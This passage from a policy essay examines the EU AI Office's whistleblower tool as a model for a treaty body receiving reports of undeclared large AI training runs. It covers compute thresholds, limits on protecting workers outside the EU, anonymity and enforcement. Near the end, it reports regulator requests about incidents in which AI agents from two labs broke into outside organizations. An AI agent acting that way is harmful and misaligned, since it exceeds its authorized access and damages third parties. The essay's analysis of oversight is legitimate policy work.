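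National law may also cause delays. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies without national legislation, but employees get the rights it refers to through each state's whistleblower law. Koivula and Koch, in a guide written before the tool opened, warn that some states may be slow to add the AI Act to those laws. States that copied the directive's list may have to amend it, unlike those whose laws already cover every kind of illegal conduct.

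### An engineer in California

Suppose the hardware engineer in the test case works in San Francisco, for an American lab that sells its models in Europe. The AI Act has a duty much like the treaty's requirement to declare large training runs. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. Her lab's run would use 2.4 × 10^25 operations and pass the threshold in the fifth week. The lab couldn't wait until then to notify the Commission, because the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before a large run starts.

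Splitting the run in two wouldn't help the lab avoid the threshold either, because the threshold applies to cumulative computation and the Commission treats further training by the same provider as part of the same model.

A lab might argue that the duty to notify does not cover a model it keeps for its own research, because the AI Act regulates models that a company places on the EU market. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service sold in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive would protect somebody who reported a risk that arose only from internal use. A treaty should avoid this gap by basing the duty to declare on the size of the training run, wherever the lab plans to use the model.

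If the act does apply, the channel lets the engineer report anonymously to specialists at an authority that can fine her employer. Help Net Security reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum would be €150 million.

It can't protect her job. Koivula and Koch explain that EU law has to govern the working relationship, which they take to include anyone based in the EU:

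| Place of work | Contract | Protection under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | French | Yes |
| Paris | Californian | Yes |
| San Francisco | French | Yes |
| San Francisco | Californian | No |

The engineer is in the last row, so the lab could dismiss her or sue her over her confidentiality agreement, and the AI Office could do nothing about it. American law might help her, but not on the basis of her report to the AI Office. California's SB 53 doesn't name foreign regulators among its protected recipients. AIWI suggests that she might qualify for the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program if her information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. She would have to report to the Commission separately, and an undeclared training run may not have misled any shareholders.

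Her safety therefore depends on staying anonymous, which becomes harder once the Office acts. The Office can send the lab a request for information, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under the AI Act, a request to a model provider must state its purpose and identify the information required. If the lab receives a question about one unannounced run, it will look at the six people who knew. The Office could hide her by putting the same question to every large developer. It already sent questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies in August 2026.

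### Criticism and replies

The delay in protection drew the most comment. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the Commission acknowledged the problem and stressed the encryption that hides whistleblowers' identities. The reply was honest but incomplete, because encryption doesn't stop a manager from recognizing the facts in a question.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* welcomes the tool but points out that the Office can't protect American workers from retaliation. AIWI responds to the same objection by comparing the Office to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2021 paid 20% of its whistleblower rewards to people outside the United States, many of whom it presumably couldn't protect either. But the SEC's rewards give people a good reason to take the risk, and the AI Office offers no rewards.

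Freshfields, a law firm, warns that the tool may increase companies' legal and reputational risks, and advises them to encourage internal reporting. In the test case, the managers are hiding the run, so an internal report would only warn them.

The Commission's invitation deserves more criticism than it has received, because it covers reports that the directive may not protect. According to AIWI, the Office welcomes information about possible breaches of the AI Act and about anything else that might threaten people's health, their fundamental rights or public trust. The directive protects reports about breaches of particular laws. An employee who reports a danger that no law yet forbids may therefore have no protection, even in the EU. A treaty body could also welcome such reports, but its reporting form should state which kinds are protected.

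The Office may also lack the capacity to handle reports. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel could help assess a technical report, but each expert who saw the details would add to the risk of a leak.

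Much of the favorable commentary comes from groups that wanted the channel or helped with it. Blueprint had campaigned for one, and Koch founded AIWI. AIWI writes that it can't verify the protections in practice and that the Office has yet to prove it can enforce the rules.

### The record up to December 2026

There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used the tool, and no public case that began with a report through it. The directive requires member states, not the Commission, to supply annual figures. The lack of public information may mean that nobody has reported anything useful, or that the Office is protecting its sources.

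The Office's enforcement so far can be explained without an informant. It sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organizations. The companies had already voluntarily disclosed documents, which the Office found insufficient.

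Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents, which leaves both companies and employees uncertain. An employee at either lab who knew more about the incidents would need only reasonable grounds to believe that she was reporting a breach, but she would have to form that belief about a question that experts have not settled.

### How far the case supports a treaty body

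The tool is good evidence that an international recipient can adopt much of the directive without being legally required to. The Office chose its own deadlines, restricted access to reports, set up an anonymous inbox and promised not to reveal a source without consent, all without needing permission from the United States or any other country where labs operate. Its complaints tool improves on the directive, because the Office passes a complaint to a national authority only with the complainant's prior consent. A treaty body could copy these rules at once. Without usage figures, though, it is unclear whether lab employees will trust such a recipient.

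The Office's power over companies is much harder to copy. The Office can question an American lab directly because the lab wants to sell in Europe, and it can fine the lab for breaking the rules. A treaty body would have no market, so it would have to ask State A for access to the site, and State A might be hiding the run. The treaty's members could agree to exclude models from states that refuse inspections, but the decision would be theirs, and some could lose valuable trade.

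The AI Office also investigates companies, not EU member states. If a French ministry helped a lab conceal a run, the tool would be the right place to report the lab but not the ministry. The ECB's whistleblowing platform is closer to what a treaty needs on this point, because it accepts reports that a national banking supervisor has broken EU law, as well as reports about banks. But the supervisor and the ECB both answer to the EU's Court of Justice, whereas a treaty body and State A may have no court in common.

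The engineer in San Francisco is therefore an imperfect stand-in for the employee in State A. She has less formal protection, since the United States has promised the EU nothing about people who report to the AI Office, whereas State A would have accepted duties under the treaty. But she probably has nothing worse to fear than her employer, and she can argue her case before an independent court, while the employee in State A may have to fear the police. If many Californians used the tool, that would suggest that people in open countries will report a company to a foreign authority. It would be much weaker evidence about whether anyone would report their own government.
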